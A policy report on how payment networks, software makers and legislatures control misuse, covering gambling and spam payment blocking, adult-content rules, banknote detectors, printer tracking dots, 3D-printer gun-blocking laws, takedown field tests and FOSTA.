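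The acquiring bank is also cautious because it has to refund customers if the merchant disappears. A low-risk shop might pay less than 2% of its revenue for card processing, while a high-risk one might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days. With sales of $1 million a month and a 180-day holdback, a merchant would have about $600,000 held by the bank, and could lose it all after a complaint of criminal activity.

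### Online gambling

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006 relies on state and other federal laws to determine which bets are illegal, and it doesn't penalize the people who place them. It prohibits anyone "engaged in the business of betting or wagering" from knowingly accepting payment for unlawful internet gambling. Many of those businesses were abroad, so Congress also told regulators to make American payment companies block these payments.

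The Federal Reserve and Treasury's final rule, *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling* (2008), requires payment companies to have policies "reasonably designed" to block illegal bets, but does not make them liable for every bet that gets through. According to the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, the duty covers the card network, the cardholder's bank, the merchant's bank and any outside processor. They can satisfy the rule with a system of merchant codes that lets them identify and decline suspect payments. A bank can rely on the network's written statement that its system complies, so one network's design can satisfy the rule for thousands of banks.

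The regulators based the duty on what existing systems could do. They exempted American banks sending customers' wire transfers abroad, because the transfer messages do not show what a payment is for. They also declined to publish a list of illegal gambling sites, because they would have had to interpret every state's gambling law and the sites could easily change the names on their payments.

Card companies had built the code system years earlier. A December 2002 report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, found that Visa and Mastercard had adapted their codes around 1998 so that banks could recognize online gambling. Eight large issuing banks, which handled more than 80% of US purchases on the two networks, had all started blocking these payments by June 2002. The banks told investigators they were worried about fraud, the unclear legal status of online betting, and customers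 who refused to pay. Some gamblers had argued in court that they owed nothing because the bank had helped them place an illegal bet.

Not every bank acted willingly. Mondaq's *Citibank Promises To Block Online Gambling Credit Card Charges* reports that Citibank, with about 12% of the US credit card market, resisted blocking gambling payments until New York's attorney general investigated it. In 2002 it agreed to block them and to give $400,000 to groups that help problem gamblers. Existing gambling laws and the risk of unpaid debts thus explain most of the early blocking. The 2006 Act required the banks that had held out to start blocking and prevented the others from stopping.

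From the beginning, gambling sites could evade the system by giving banks a false code, sending payments through another merchant's account, or using an online payment service that hid the payment's purpose. In 2011 federal prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites with disguising bets as purchases of goods such as jewelry and golf balls.

The other weakness was that an accurate code identified a payment as gambling but did not show whether the gambling was legal. An American visiting a country where online betting was lawful could have a payment declined there. Gambling and the Law's *The New UIGEA Regulations* describes how North Dakota and New Hampshire sold lottery subscriptions online until Visa moved state lottery tickets from the code for government services to 7995, the gambling code.

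Legal online casino games began in New Jersey in November 2013, but many banks kept declining payments for them. Mastercard payments succeeded 73% of the time and Visa payments 44%, while American Express and Discover approved none, according to Associated Press' *Firm*. All four faced the same federal law, so the differences must come largely from business decisions. A company that routed payments for three casinos said 44% of players could fund an account by credit card in March 2014 and 60% of those whose cards failed succeeded with a bank transfer. On those figures, about 22 of every 100 players could use neither method.

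In the Act, Congress told regulators to ensure that their rules did not block lawful gambling, but the regulators concluded that they had no power to make a bank process any payment. The Act also protects a bank from liability for blocking a payment that it reasonably believes to be illegal. A bank earns little from a single bet and can't easily check whether it is legal, and economic theory predicts the most overblocking under those conditions.

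In April 2015 the card companies introduced separate codes for legal online gambling, largely in response to complaints from licensed operators, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *Processing Credit Card Payments for Online Gaming and Fantasy Sports* (2015). Banks could approve licensed casinos under code 7801 while declining 7995, but did not have to. When sports betting spread in 2018, it shared code 7801 with online casinos. Fox Rothschild's *Card Schemes And Issuers Grapple With U.S. Sports Betting Dilemma* (2018) suggested a new code so that a bank could accept one without the other. A bank that relies on codes can apply a legal distinction between bets only if the codes record it.

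### Pills, watches and pirated software

No statute like the gambling act required card networks to look for spammers, and in 2007 a federal appeals court held that Visa and Mastercard were not liable for processing payments to websites that sold infringing photographs. Instead, researchers and brand owners pushed to cut off spammers' accounts.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam and identified the sellers behind sites offering drugs, replica luxury goods and pirated software. They then tried to buy 120 products, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. The card issuer's records showed which acquiring bank had handled each sale.

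The banks authorized 76 of the purchases, which involved only 13 acquiring banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis, served the sellers behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. A spammer could replace a web address for about a dollar, but getting a new merchant account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues continued buying for four months and encountered just one new bank.

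The 95% figure measures the volume of spam, not sales. It assumes that each seller used the same bank for all its websites, which the test purchases mostly confirmed. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) also cautioned that much spam does not directly sell anything. Closing sellers' accounts at the three banks would not have affected spam that carried viruses, for example.

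A brand owner could buy a counterfeit of its own product and report the sale to the card network under agreements that a White House office had helped negotiate. The network identified the acquiring bank and told it to act or face fines. Visa also tightened its rules on online drug sales in June 2011.

McCoy and colleagues followed 40 networks of sellers for about two years, made 429 successful purchases and obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. Merchant accounts usually disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a seller whose account was no longer in use.

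| Next attempted purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 49 | 3 | 18 | 2 |
| Different bank | 66 | 25 | 18 | 8 |
| No successful purchase | 26 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks. But drug sellers were no more likely to stop taking cards after a complaint (13%) than when an account closed without one (18%). For software sellers, the figures were 38% and 18%, though only 16 software accounts received complaints. Some purchases may also have failed because the seller recognized an undercover buyer.

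One large software manufacturer pursued every new account that software pirates opened, and in November 2011 a sales network called OEMPay told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for another bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such networks had closed. In the drug trade, complaints were less thorough and profits were larger, but one advertiser still said that "fucking Visa is burning us with napalm".

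Some surviving sellers demanded photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, and one advertiser said only about 10% of its orders then went through. Two software sellers dropped the complaining company's products but kept selling other pirated brands, since only a brand's owner could complain about sales of that brand. In 2010, close to 90% of drug sales had used the correct merchant code. After Visa classified those codes as high-risk, about half of sales used a false one, and the proportion later approached 70%.

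Losing card payments can also reduce demand. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked database of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. This suggests that people move to a substitute only if it is convenient as well as available. The finding does not show how many attacks stopped, because some customers may have moved to a competitor that still took PayPal.

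### Mastercard's standards for adult websites

In the gambling and counterfeiting cases, payment companies mostly decided whom to serve. In April 2021 Mastercard went further and announced how adult websites should operate. Its statement, Mastercard's *Protecting our network, protecting you*, lists these requirements:

- documented consent, and proof of age and identity, for everyone in a video or picture
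- proof of age and identity for the person who uploads it
- review of material before publication
- resolution of complaints about illegal or nonconsensual material within seven business days
- a way for people shown in the material to ask for its removal.

Sites must also monitor livestreams as they happen, according to the *Mastercard Impact Report* by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry. The ACLU's *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers* reports that the rules forbid certain search terms, so they affect a site's search function as well as its upload page.

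US law required much less than Mastercard did. Producers of explicit material already had to keep records of performers' ages and identities, but Mastercard made the websites collect them too. Federal law did not require sites to review users' videos before publication, and Section 230 broadly protected sites that didn't. Mastercard took its aim from laws against publishing abuse images and, in many states, intimate images without consent, but it chose the method itself.

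The requirements reached websites through a chain of contracts. Acquiring banks had to certify that their adult merchants had effective controls, as BloombergQuint's *Mastercard Rewrites Rules for Banks Backing Pornography Sellers* reports. The banks therefore needed evidence from merchants, who needed documents from their users. Patreon, a site where fans pay creators a subscription, required its adult creators to upload government identification from October 15, 2021, according to its *Creator policy engagement program update* (2021). Some also had to document the consent of other people in their work. Patreon named Mastercard as the source of both requirements, which is unusually direct evidence of what caused the change.

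Pornhub had changed before these standards existed. On December 4, 2020, a New York Times column described videos of rape and child abuse on the site, and Visa and Mastercard said they would investigate. Four days later, Pornhub limited uploads to verified users and removed most download buttons. The card companies stopped processing its payments on December 10. By December 14, it was taking down everything from unverified uploaders, which reduced its library from more than 13 million videos to about 3 million. The bad publicity and the threat of losing card payments arrived almost together, so it's unclear from the dates how much each contributed to the upload rule. The mass removal is easier to link to the loss of card payments because it came within days of it, but Pornhub also faced possible lawsuits and legislation.

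Pornhub's redesign did not persuade Mastercard to return. The site also earned money from advertising, which a ban on viewers' card payments does not stop. In August 2022, Mastercard told banks to suspend payments to TrafficJunky, the advertising business of Pornhub's owner (Mastercard, 2022). A week earlier, a federal judge had allowed a woman to continue suing Visa over videos of her abuse on the site. Mastercard cited the ruling but said its concern was that advertising indirectly funded Pornhub.

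### Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 the game store Steam banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It removed a large number of adult games, many with incest themes. About a week later itch.io, a smaller store popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search and browsing pages while it reviewed them. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had been urging payment companies to stop serving stores that sold games about rape and incest.

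Mastercard said on August 1 that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, Steam's owner, replied that Mastercard had spoken to Valve's payment processors and banks rather than to Valve directly. According to Valve, the processors had rejected its policy of selling any legal game and cited a Mastercard rule. That rule covers illegal sales and any others that Mastercard alone judges might damage its goodwill.

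The two accounts are compatible, because a network can issue a vague rule and a processor that faces the fines can interpret it cautiously without anyone at the network looking at a game. Steam's new policy names payment companies, so their influence is much clearer here than in Pornhub's case. The role of law is weaker, since some of the games may have been illegal in particular countries, but no new law explains why stores withdrew them worldwide within a few days.

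### The dispute over private rules

In August 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a coalition that included sex workers' and anti-trafficking groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard. ACLU's *MasterCard Inc. Complaint* (2023) argues that Mastercard's adult-content policy is an unfair business practice that seriously harms sex workers "with no demonstrable benefit". The critics say that lawful material has disappeared and that performers have lost income.

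The claim about benefits is hard to accept in full, because checking the identity and consent of everyone in a video should prevent at least some abusive uploads. The objection about procedure is stronger. Mastercard's published requirements include an appeal for people who want a video removed, but none for an uploader whose lawful video a site has rejected. That uploader has no contract with Mastercard and can't ask a court to review its standards as it would a statute. Switching networks is seldom possible either. Levchenko and colleagues saw it as an advantage against spammers that only Visa and Mastercard had the reach they needed, but a lawful business that loses both networks would also struggle to replace them.

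Payment companies do carry real risks. Banks had to absorb gambling debts that customers refused to pay, acquiring banks owe refunds when a merchant vanishes, and Visa had to defend itself in the Pornhub lawsuit. A network that knowingly handles money from child abuse could face criminal charges. These risks justify checks on whether material is illegal, but they do much less to justify a rule that lets a company refuse lawful sales to protect its goodwill.

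### Nudification services

Officials have asked payment companies to use the same power against nudification. On August 22, 2025, a group of State Attorneys General (2025) wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about sexual deepfakes. Forty-seven attorneys general took part, according to *State and Territory Attorneys General Urge Tech and Payment Platforms* (2025), a release from their national association, NAAG. They asked how the companies identified sellers of deepfake tools and content, and asked them to commit to doing more.

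Missoula Current reports that the letter asked payment companies to do more than remove sellers after being notified. The letter said the companies "should be actively working to identify and remove any such sellers", and the attorneys general wanted action like the Pornhub cutoff. Five of the six companies did not immediately respond to questions from Payments Dive.

The letter only made a request, but some of its senders could sue. The South Carolina Attorney General's *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025) warned the companies of "potential legal consequences". Such threats can be unconstitutional. In 2015 Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Backpage, a classified advertising site, after an Illinois sheriff wrote to them about its sex advertisements. A federal appeals court ruled that the sheriff had probably violated the First Amendment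 by using threats to make them cut off a publisher whose content was largely lawful. The attorneys general have a better case if they confine their demands to sellers of illegal images or of tools made to produce them.

Payment companies also face pressure not to drop customers. Two weeks before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order against banks that refuse customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. Dropping a site that advertises undressing strangers would plausibly not violate that policy. A general image editor that some customers misuse is a harder case, because its merchant code would show only that it sells software or digital goods.

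Experience with counterfeit drugs suggests that nudification sites would respond to closures by using false codes and new accounts, and that occasional complaints would mostly move them from one bank to another. Persistent test purchases could do more, especially against services that depend on impulsive customers with ordinary cards. Payment pressure can also reach sites that distribute AI models, such as Civitai, which banned models of real people in 2025 while its card processor was threatening to leave. Such pressure can't stop people from running free models they have already downloaded.

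## Controls built into copiers, image editors and 3D printers

Payment networks, mail providers and video hosts handle what one user sends to another, but a color copier or image editor can work on one person's desk without its maker seeing anything. In that respect, these tools are more like AI models, especially downloadable ones. In the 1990s, some makers of such tools added controls meant to prevent users' crimes.

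### Banknote detection

As color copiers and scanners improved in the early 1990s, the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a group to study the threat to banknotes, according to Currency News. Home computers then made counterfeiting even easier. In May 2000 the banks' governors authorized a system to stop people from copying notes with home computers, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004).

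Under the Counterfeit Deterrence System, a central bank embeds a digital watermark, a pattern that software can find but people normally overlook, in the artwork of its notes. A detector in the copier, scanner or program looks for the watermark and, if it finds one, stops the job and alerts the user. Digimarc, a watermarking company, wrote the detector for the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which then had 27 members. Software companies could not see the source code, according to *Software Detection of Currency*. In Photoshop, the detector prevents customers from opening detailed images of banknotes, as Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* explains.

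Adobe added the anti-counterfeiting technology at the central banks' request, "but not because of any law requiring it", Bradner wrote in *Cisco next time?* (2004). The Federal Reserve described the banks as "soliciting the support" of the industry, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). However, the European Union already had a formal proposal to make such technology compulsory for all software companies, according to CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*. Refusing the request might have made a mandate more likely.

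Adobe was unlikely to have to pay for its users' counterfeiting, but the change also added little burden. The central banks had commissioned the detector, and Adobe said it slowed Photoshop by "just a fraction of a second". A company may accept such a small burden out of goodwill, or to avoid an argument with governments.

Adobe did not tell its customers about the detector, again at the bankers' request, and they found out when one of them had trouble opening an image of a $20 bill in the new Photoshop CS. On January 7, 2004, Kevin Connor, who managed the product, emailed Richard Wall of the Bank of Canada under the subject line "Cat's out of the bag". Connor wrote that the outcry had taken longer than he expected and asked Wall to approve a reply to customers. Foster (2004), in *Cat's out of the bag*, forwarded the exchange from the Federal Reserve the next day and commented that the situation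 was "unfolding much as we anticipated". None of them was writing for the public, so the emails are good evidence of how closely Adobe and the central banks worked together, but they contain no threat of legislation.

Connor conceded in the draft that the detector would block lawful uses of banknote images. A designer wanting to show a $20 bill in a brochure would have to ask the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing for an approved image that Photoshop could open. This is over-removal, but legitimate users have a way around it, which the owner of a wrongly deleted video often lacks.

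Customers filled Adobe's message boards with complaints about censorship, and some feared that Adobe would block copyrighted or adult images next. Security expert Bruce Schneier told CBS News that the anti-counterfeiting system "stops the casual counterfeiter" and that he could think of no ill effects. But Gene Spafford, a security expert at Purdue University, thought Adobe should have told customers about the system prominently, and wondered how closely the company had been able to examine code that someone else wrote.

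After similar complaints, Apple dropped its plan to search iPhones, but Adobe kept the detector. One likely reason is that the detector only stops Photoshop from opening the picture, while Apple would have reported some users to NCMEC. The Bank for International Settlements said the technology could not track anyone's use of a computer. The system is still in use, and Digimarc extended its contract to the end of 2029 (Digimarc, 2022).

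Its effect on counterfeiting is harder to establish, because central banks were also redesigning their notes. Wall said that nearly all counterfeit currency in Canada came from personal computers and ink-jet printers, and that people who knew how to use a PC had largely replaced highly skilled counterfeiters. These casual offenders are the most likely to give up when a program blocks them.

### Tracking dots

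Many color laser printers have a different control that helps police trace printed pages. The printer adds a repeating pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimeter across. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compared test pages from its supporters and decoded the pattern used by one line of Xerox printers. The dots recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing, according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. Researchers later found further types of pattern in 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018).

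*Tracking dots in printers* (2016) reconstructs the history from government documents. European central banks worried about color copying, and the manufacturers, almost all of them Japanese, proposed a "voluntary arrangement" through their trade association. The arrangement seems to have begun in 1993. Every year each manufacturer sent the association a list of its codes. An investigator could scan a counterfeit note into a program called BITMAP to identify the manufacturer, which then helped identify the machine at no charge. By 1998 about 23 countries were receiving the program.

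The same history suggests that manufacturers agreed because they feared strict regulation. This is plausible, but the documents it quotes are better evidence of the arrangement than of the motive. EFF attributes the marks to a request from the US Secret Service, which admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers. The two accounts are compatible, since the Secret Service also took part in the central banks' scheme. Neither account involves a statute. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* quotes a 2014 abstract in which Maya Embar and two colleagues wrote that no law or regulation required printer companies to track users this way.

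No law limited the use of the codes either, as EFF complained in *Is Your Printer Spying On You?* EFF worried that governments could use the dots to find out who wrote anonymous political pamphlets. The Secret Service said it used the dots only to investigate counterfeiting. In Europe their use widened, and by 2007 Europol, the EU's police agency, was handling more tracing requests about other documents than about forged euros.

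Photoshop's critics had feared the same kind of expansion, but expansion is much easier with the dots. They appear on every page, whatever it contains, so police can use them for a new purpose without changing any printers. A banknote detector, by contrast, recognizes only images that carry the watermark.

### Laws on 3D printers and guns

New York and California have tried to use statutes to get controls built into 3D printers, as central banks did by request with copiers and image editors. A 3D printer builds an object out of thin layers of plastic or another material. The user starts with a digital model, which a program called a slicer converts into instructions for each layer. The printer's built-in software, or firmware, carries out those instructions. Some models available online are of guns and gun parts.

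California already makes it a crime to 3D-print a gun without a manufacturer's license. The law is hard to enforce because homemade guns usually have no serial number and buyers can avoid a background check. US police reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to the federal government in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023 (Lieb 2026, *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*). The federal figures do not show how many of these guns were 3D-printed.

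New York's governor signed the first of the two laws on May 27, 2026. It requires state agencies to convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards for "blocking technology". The state then has nine months to issue rules, and the requirement takes effect a year later, according to Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*. The earliest it could take effect is therefore 2029. If the experts decide that blocking is not technologically feasible, the state does not have to issue rules until they decide that it is, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*.

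California's AB 2047, a bill sponsored by the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety, became much weaker in the legislature. The June version would have banned, from December 2029, the sale of 3D printers that lacked blocking technology, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It would also have created a state list of compliant models and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns.

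The final law, which the state enacted in September, contains none of these provisions. It bans the sale of printers that lack blocking technology, but only if ASTM International, a private standards organization, first publishes a standard showing that the technology is feasible. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), the California Department of Justice must start checking for a standard by July 1, 2027. If it finds one, it has 24 months to publish its own requirements, and the ban begins a year after that. If the department found a standard on July 1, 2027, and took the full 24 months, the ban could begin in mid-2030. If ASTM has published no standard by July 1, 2029, the department can stop checking.

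As of December 2026, neither California nor New York requires a 3D printer to block anything. California also exempts existing printers, so people can keep the ones they own, according to *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026). Both legislatures made the blocking requirement depend on an engineering finding, but New York left that finding to experts convened by the state. Manufacturers can help write ASTM standards, which gives the companies that California wants to regulate some influence over whether the ban ever starts.

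### How blocking would work, and the objections

Both laws assume that software will compare every design with a digital library of firearm parts before printing starts and reject anything too similar. New York allows the state to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized. A search for identical files would miss slightly altered designs, so developers propose to compare shapes, dimensions and other structural features. An employee of Physna, which makes this kind of software, told Lieb that geometric search was mature and "ready to be applied to this problem".

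The June version of California's bill described two places for the check. The printer's firmware could examine instructions as they arrived, or the printer could accept instructions only from one approved slicer that had already examined the model. The second option would stop owners from using other slicers, including free ones. The bill also called for limits on missed gun parts and wrongly blocked jobs, but expressly did not require the check to be perfect.

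The main engineering objection is that the software can check only an object's shape, which doesn't reliably show whether it functions as a gun part. Stevenson (2026), in *Why US States Are Pursuing 3D Printer Gun-Detection Laws*, accepts that a detector could find specific geometries but argues that there are countless ways to evade it. Looser matching would catch more variants but also flag more harmless objects. Rory Mir of EFF cited pipes and an S-shaped wall hook, which might resemble a part that converts a rifle into a machine gun.

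Even a low error rate would affect many people. Bill Decker, head of the Association of 3D Printing, says there are more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If each ran one lawful job a week and the software wrongly blocked one job in a thousand, owners would lose about 3,000 lawful jobs a week. These errors would interfere with the main use of a 3D printer, which is making parts, whereas few Photoshop users ever need a detailed banknote image.

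Mir also warned that online checks would raise privacy problems, because users would have to send every design, including trade secrets, to somebody else's server. A check inside the printer would avoid this, but a machine that costs a few hundred dollars may not have enough computing power. Fabbaloo expects that some brands might leave New York, or that manufacturers might pay an outside company to check files and pass the cost on to customers.

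Decker's association supports both states' legislation, but Decker told Lieb that "it's not going to work" because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere. This objection applies most to determined gunmakers. Everytown also wants to stop teenagers who download a popular design and print it at home. A detector that recognized only common files might stop some of them, though nobody has yet tested how many would give up.

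### Banknotes and gun parts compared

Three differences explain why a control that worked tolerably well for banknotes may work badly for guns.

| | Banknote detection | Firearm blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Targets to recognize | A limited set of notes, which issuers can mark for the detector | Any shape that works as a gun part, including new designs |
| Updates after sale | Seldom necessary if new notes carry a familiar watermark | Necessary as designs change, but hard to deliver to offline printers |
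| Uncontrolled versions | Some image editors, but few color copiers | Older printers, printers from other states and home-built machines |

Banknotes are easier to detect than guns. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG) now has 36 members, but many of them share the euro, so there are fewer than 36 currencies to recognize. The authorities that issue the notes also control their design and can make them easier to detect. Gun designers have no reason to cooperate, and some will change their files to avoid a match. New York's law covers unfinished frames and other major components as well as complete guns, and it applies to machines that carve objects out of a block as well as to 3D printers.

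Updates can partly compensate for changes in what a detector must recognize. The June version of California's bill would have required detectors to accept regular additions to the list of forbidden designs. A manufacturer can send these additions to a printer that connects to the internet, but it can't count on reaching one whose owner keeps it offline. A central bank has an easier task because, in principle, it can introduce a new note that old copiers will recognize without an update.

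Uncontrolled image editors have always existed, and Microsoft said in 2004 that it had not built the detector into Windows. But a counterfeiter also needs a good way to print the note, and *Adobe clarifies counterfeit deterrence stance* (Alberts, 2004) reports a statement by Adobe that most color copiers by then would not copy modern currency. Copiers are complicated machines made by a fairly small number of companies, but EFF points out that someone who wants to print guns can build a 3D printer from widely available equipment. EFF also expects the law to make ordinary sellers, including people selling used printers, wary of liability. The burden would then fall mostly on buyers who were never going to make a gun.

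Misuse of an AI image generator is harder to block because a request to undress someone can involve a photograph of anybody. A hosted model is easier to update than a printer, but the owner of a downloaded model can remove its safeguards, much as the owner of a home-built machine can.

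## Field tests and natural experiments

In many of the histories so far, a legal threat coincided with a scandal or a business deal, so the timing does not show which one changed the product. Some researchers have tried to separate the law's effect from the other pressures. In a field test, they vary one thing themselves and watch how a company responds. In a natural experiment, they compare places or firms that a new law or ruling affected to different degrees.

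### Two ways to report the same picture

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether X removes a nude image faster when the complaint relies on copyright law. At the time, X could lose its safe harbor if it ignored a copyright notice, but only its own policy required it to remove nude images posted without consent.

The researchers used an AI model to generate nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked that none resembled a real person. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, 50 posts in total. Posing as the women, they reported the posts from five accounts as copyright infringement and those from the other five as nonconsensual nudity.

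X removed all 25 images reported under copyright within 25 hours (20.3 hours on average) and temporarily suspended the accounts that posted them. Within three weeks of the reports, it had removed none of the 25 images reported under its nudity policy. That policy called for immediate and permanent suspension, but X did not even notify the accounts that posted the images.

The 50 posts were not independent tests. X removed all the reported copies of a woman's picture within minutes of each other, which suggests that it handled reports in batches. But even if each account counts as one test, a random division of the ten accounts would produce a split this clean only once in 252 times.

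Legal force may not have been the only difference between the two routes. The copyright message was longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one. The nudity form, unlike the copyright form, required official identification, which could matter when the complainant is fictional. The researchers also sent the copyright reports a week later. The study covered one company and pictures of young white women. The posts averaged only about eight views, so X might treat a widely shared image differently.

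The results fit the prediction that liability after a complaint leads a firm to improve complaint handling but not detection. In a preliminary trial, X removed the copy named in a copyright report and left identical copies online, even in the same account. X also accepted copyright claims from fictitious women with randomly generated addresses, so the same procedure would work equally well for somebody making a false claim.

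### Reporting forms under the Take It Down Act

Since May 19, 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid report. Each violation can cost $53,088, according to *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026). Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms three times between May 12 and May 19. By the deadline, it had found a way to report sexual deepfakes on every service except Apple's App Store.

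X's reporting menu now included an option that named the Act, and Roblox, a gaming platform, promised a new reporting tool from May 19, the Act's deadline. The deadline is the best explanation for Roblox's timing, since a scandal would be unlikely to produce a change on exactly that date. Meta, however, told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months.

Having a reporting form does not prove that a company acts on reports, since X already had a form in 2024 when it ignored 25 reports. Repeating the audit through X's new option would show whether the Act changed how X handles reports or only added a menu option. Li told Hindi that "legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't". That is a broad conclusion to draw from one company, but a repeat audit could test it directly.

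The original audit could not measure over-removal, because every reported image violated X's policy. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act's short deadline, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". To test whether they do, researchers would also have to report lawful images and count how many the platforms removed.

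### A laboratory test of over-removal

Outsiders seldom know how many of a platform's removals are mistakes, but an experimenter in a laboratory can decide in advance which items are lawful. Fiala and Husovec used this approach in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* to study two problems that reinforce each other: hosts remove too much, and the people whose work they remove seldom object.

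Fiala and Husovec tested a remedy that Husovec had proposed in 2016. Creators could appeal a removal to an outside body, which charged fees designed to discourage hosts from wrongful removals. The remedy significantly reduced over-removal and made hosts' decisions more accurate.

Such a fee could change what the host in the earlier example removes. That host earns $0.10 from an item and risks losing $1,000 if the item is unlawful, so it removes anything with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unlawful. Suppose it must also pay $50 whenever a creator successfully challenges a removal. If every creator of a lawful item wins a challenge, the host will keep anything with less than about a 4.8% chance of being unlawful. If only 1 in 100 does, the threshold falls to about 0.06%, and the host again removes almost everything doubtful.

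The fee is therefore useful only if people contest removals, and few do under the copyright procedure. The experiment's main weakness is that its participants were not real platforms. A company might fear a regulator or a news story much more than a fee, and a creator might stay silent for reasons a laboratory cannot reproduce, such as having to reveal their home address to a hostile complainant.

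### Investment after the Cablevision ruling

Liability can also affect which products get funded. *Lost in the Clouds* (Lerner and Rafert, 2015) studies the 2008 decision that allowed Cablevision's network video recorder. Like Cablevision, cloud computing companies store customers' files on their own equipment, so the ruling made their business legally safer.

Lerner and Rafert compared venture capital investment in the United States and Europe. They also compared investment across European countries, because French and German courts had taken the opposite view, and across US court circuits, because the ruling was binding only in the Second Circuit. IP-Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Seen Boosting Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) quotes Lerner as saying that US investment increased after the ruling, after controlling for other factors. In another version of *Lost in the Clouds*, Borek,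 Christensen and colleagues concluded that the scope of copyright can have an economically significant effect on investment.

The transatlantic comparison is difficult because the court ruled in August 2008, just before the worst of the financial crisis, which may have affected American and European investors differently. The French and German rulings help, since a general boom in American technology would not explain different trends within Europe. The comparison of US circuits is harder to interpret because a Californian company with customers in New York could also benefit from the ruling.

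The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members included Google and Microsoft, paid for the original study, *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment* (Lerner, 2011). These companies stood to gain from narrower copyright liability, which is a reason to want a replication, though it does not make the result wrong. The study also measured investment, so it can't show whether companies built their services differently.

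### FOSTA and the closure of Craigslist's personal ads

FOSTA, a 2018 US law, removed Section 230 protection from websites that knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking. The law also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, with up to 25 years in prison for aggravated violations.

The Senate passed the bill on March 21, and Craigslist closed its US personal ads two days later. The company said that "any tool or service can be misused" (Fortune, 2018) and that it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services" (KQED). The timing and the company's statement make the law's influence unusually clear. Ads for commercial sex had dominated the section, but closing it also shut out people looking for a partner.

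The Justice Department seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, on April 6, five days before FOSTA became law. The seizure followed the founders' indictment for money laundering. Studies of that spring therefore measure the combined effect of FOSTA and a prosecution that did not rely on it.

Prosecutors hardly used the new offense, though the prospect of prosecution had already led Craigslist to close its personals section. GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) found at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled such platforms, but only one under FOSTA's new criminal provision. By March 2021, no court had awarded a victim restitution or damages under that provision. Justice Department officials said the law was still new and that other statutes had worked well. A GAO director told Filter that it might be premature to call the law useless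 after three years.

### Where the advertisements went

*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) studied up to 153 US cities with at least 100,000 people. The closures affected every city at once, which left no unaffected cities for comparison. The researchers therefore measured how many sex advertisements each city had on Craigslist and Backpage before the closures, relative to its population. If the closures had an effect, the cities that had relied most on the two sites should have changed the most.

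Seven months after the closures, each lost advertisement had led to about 0.73 new ones on other sites. More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside the United States. At least two of the remaining sites moved their registration abroad in 2018, one to Paris and one to Britain.

Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant change in crime and described their estimates as precise. The ranges in this table, calculated from their published standard errors, suggest that the estimates are precise for only some outcomes.

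| Outcome | Estimated change | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Female homicides | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

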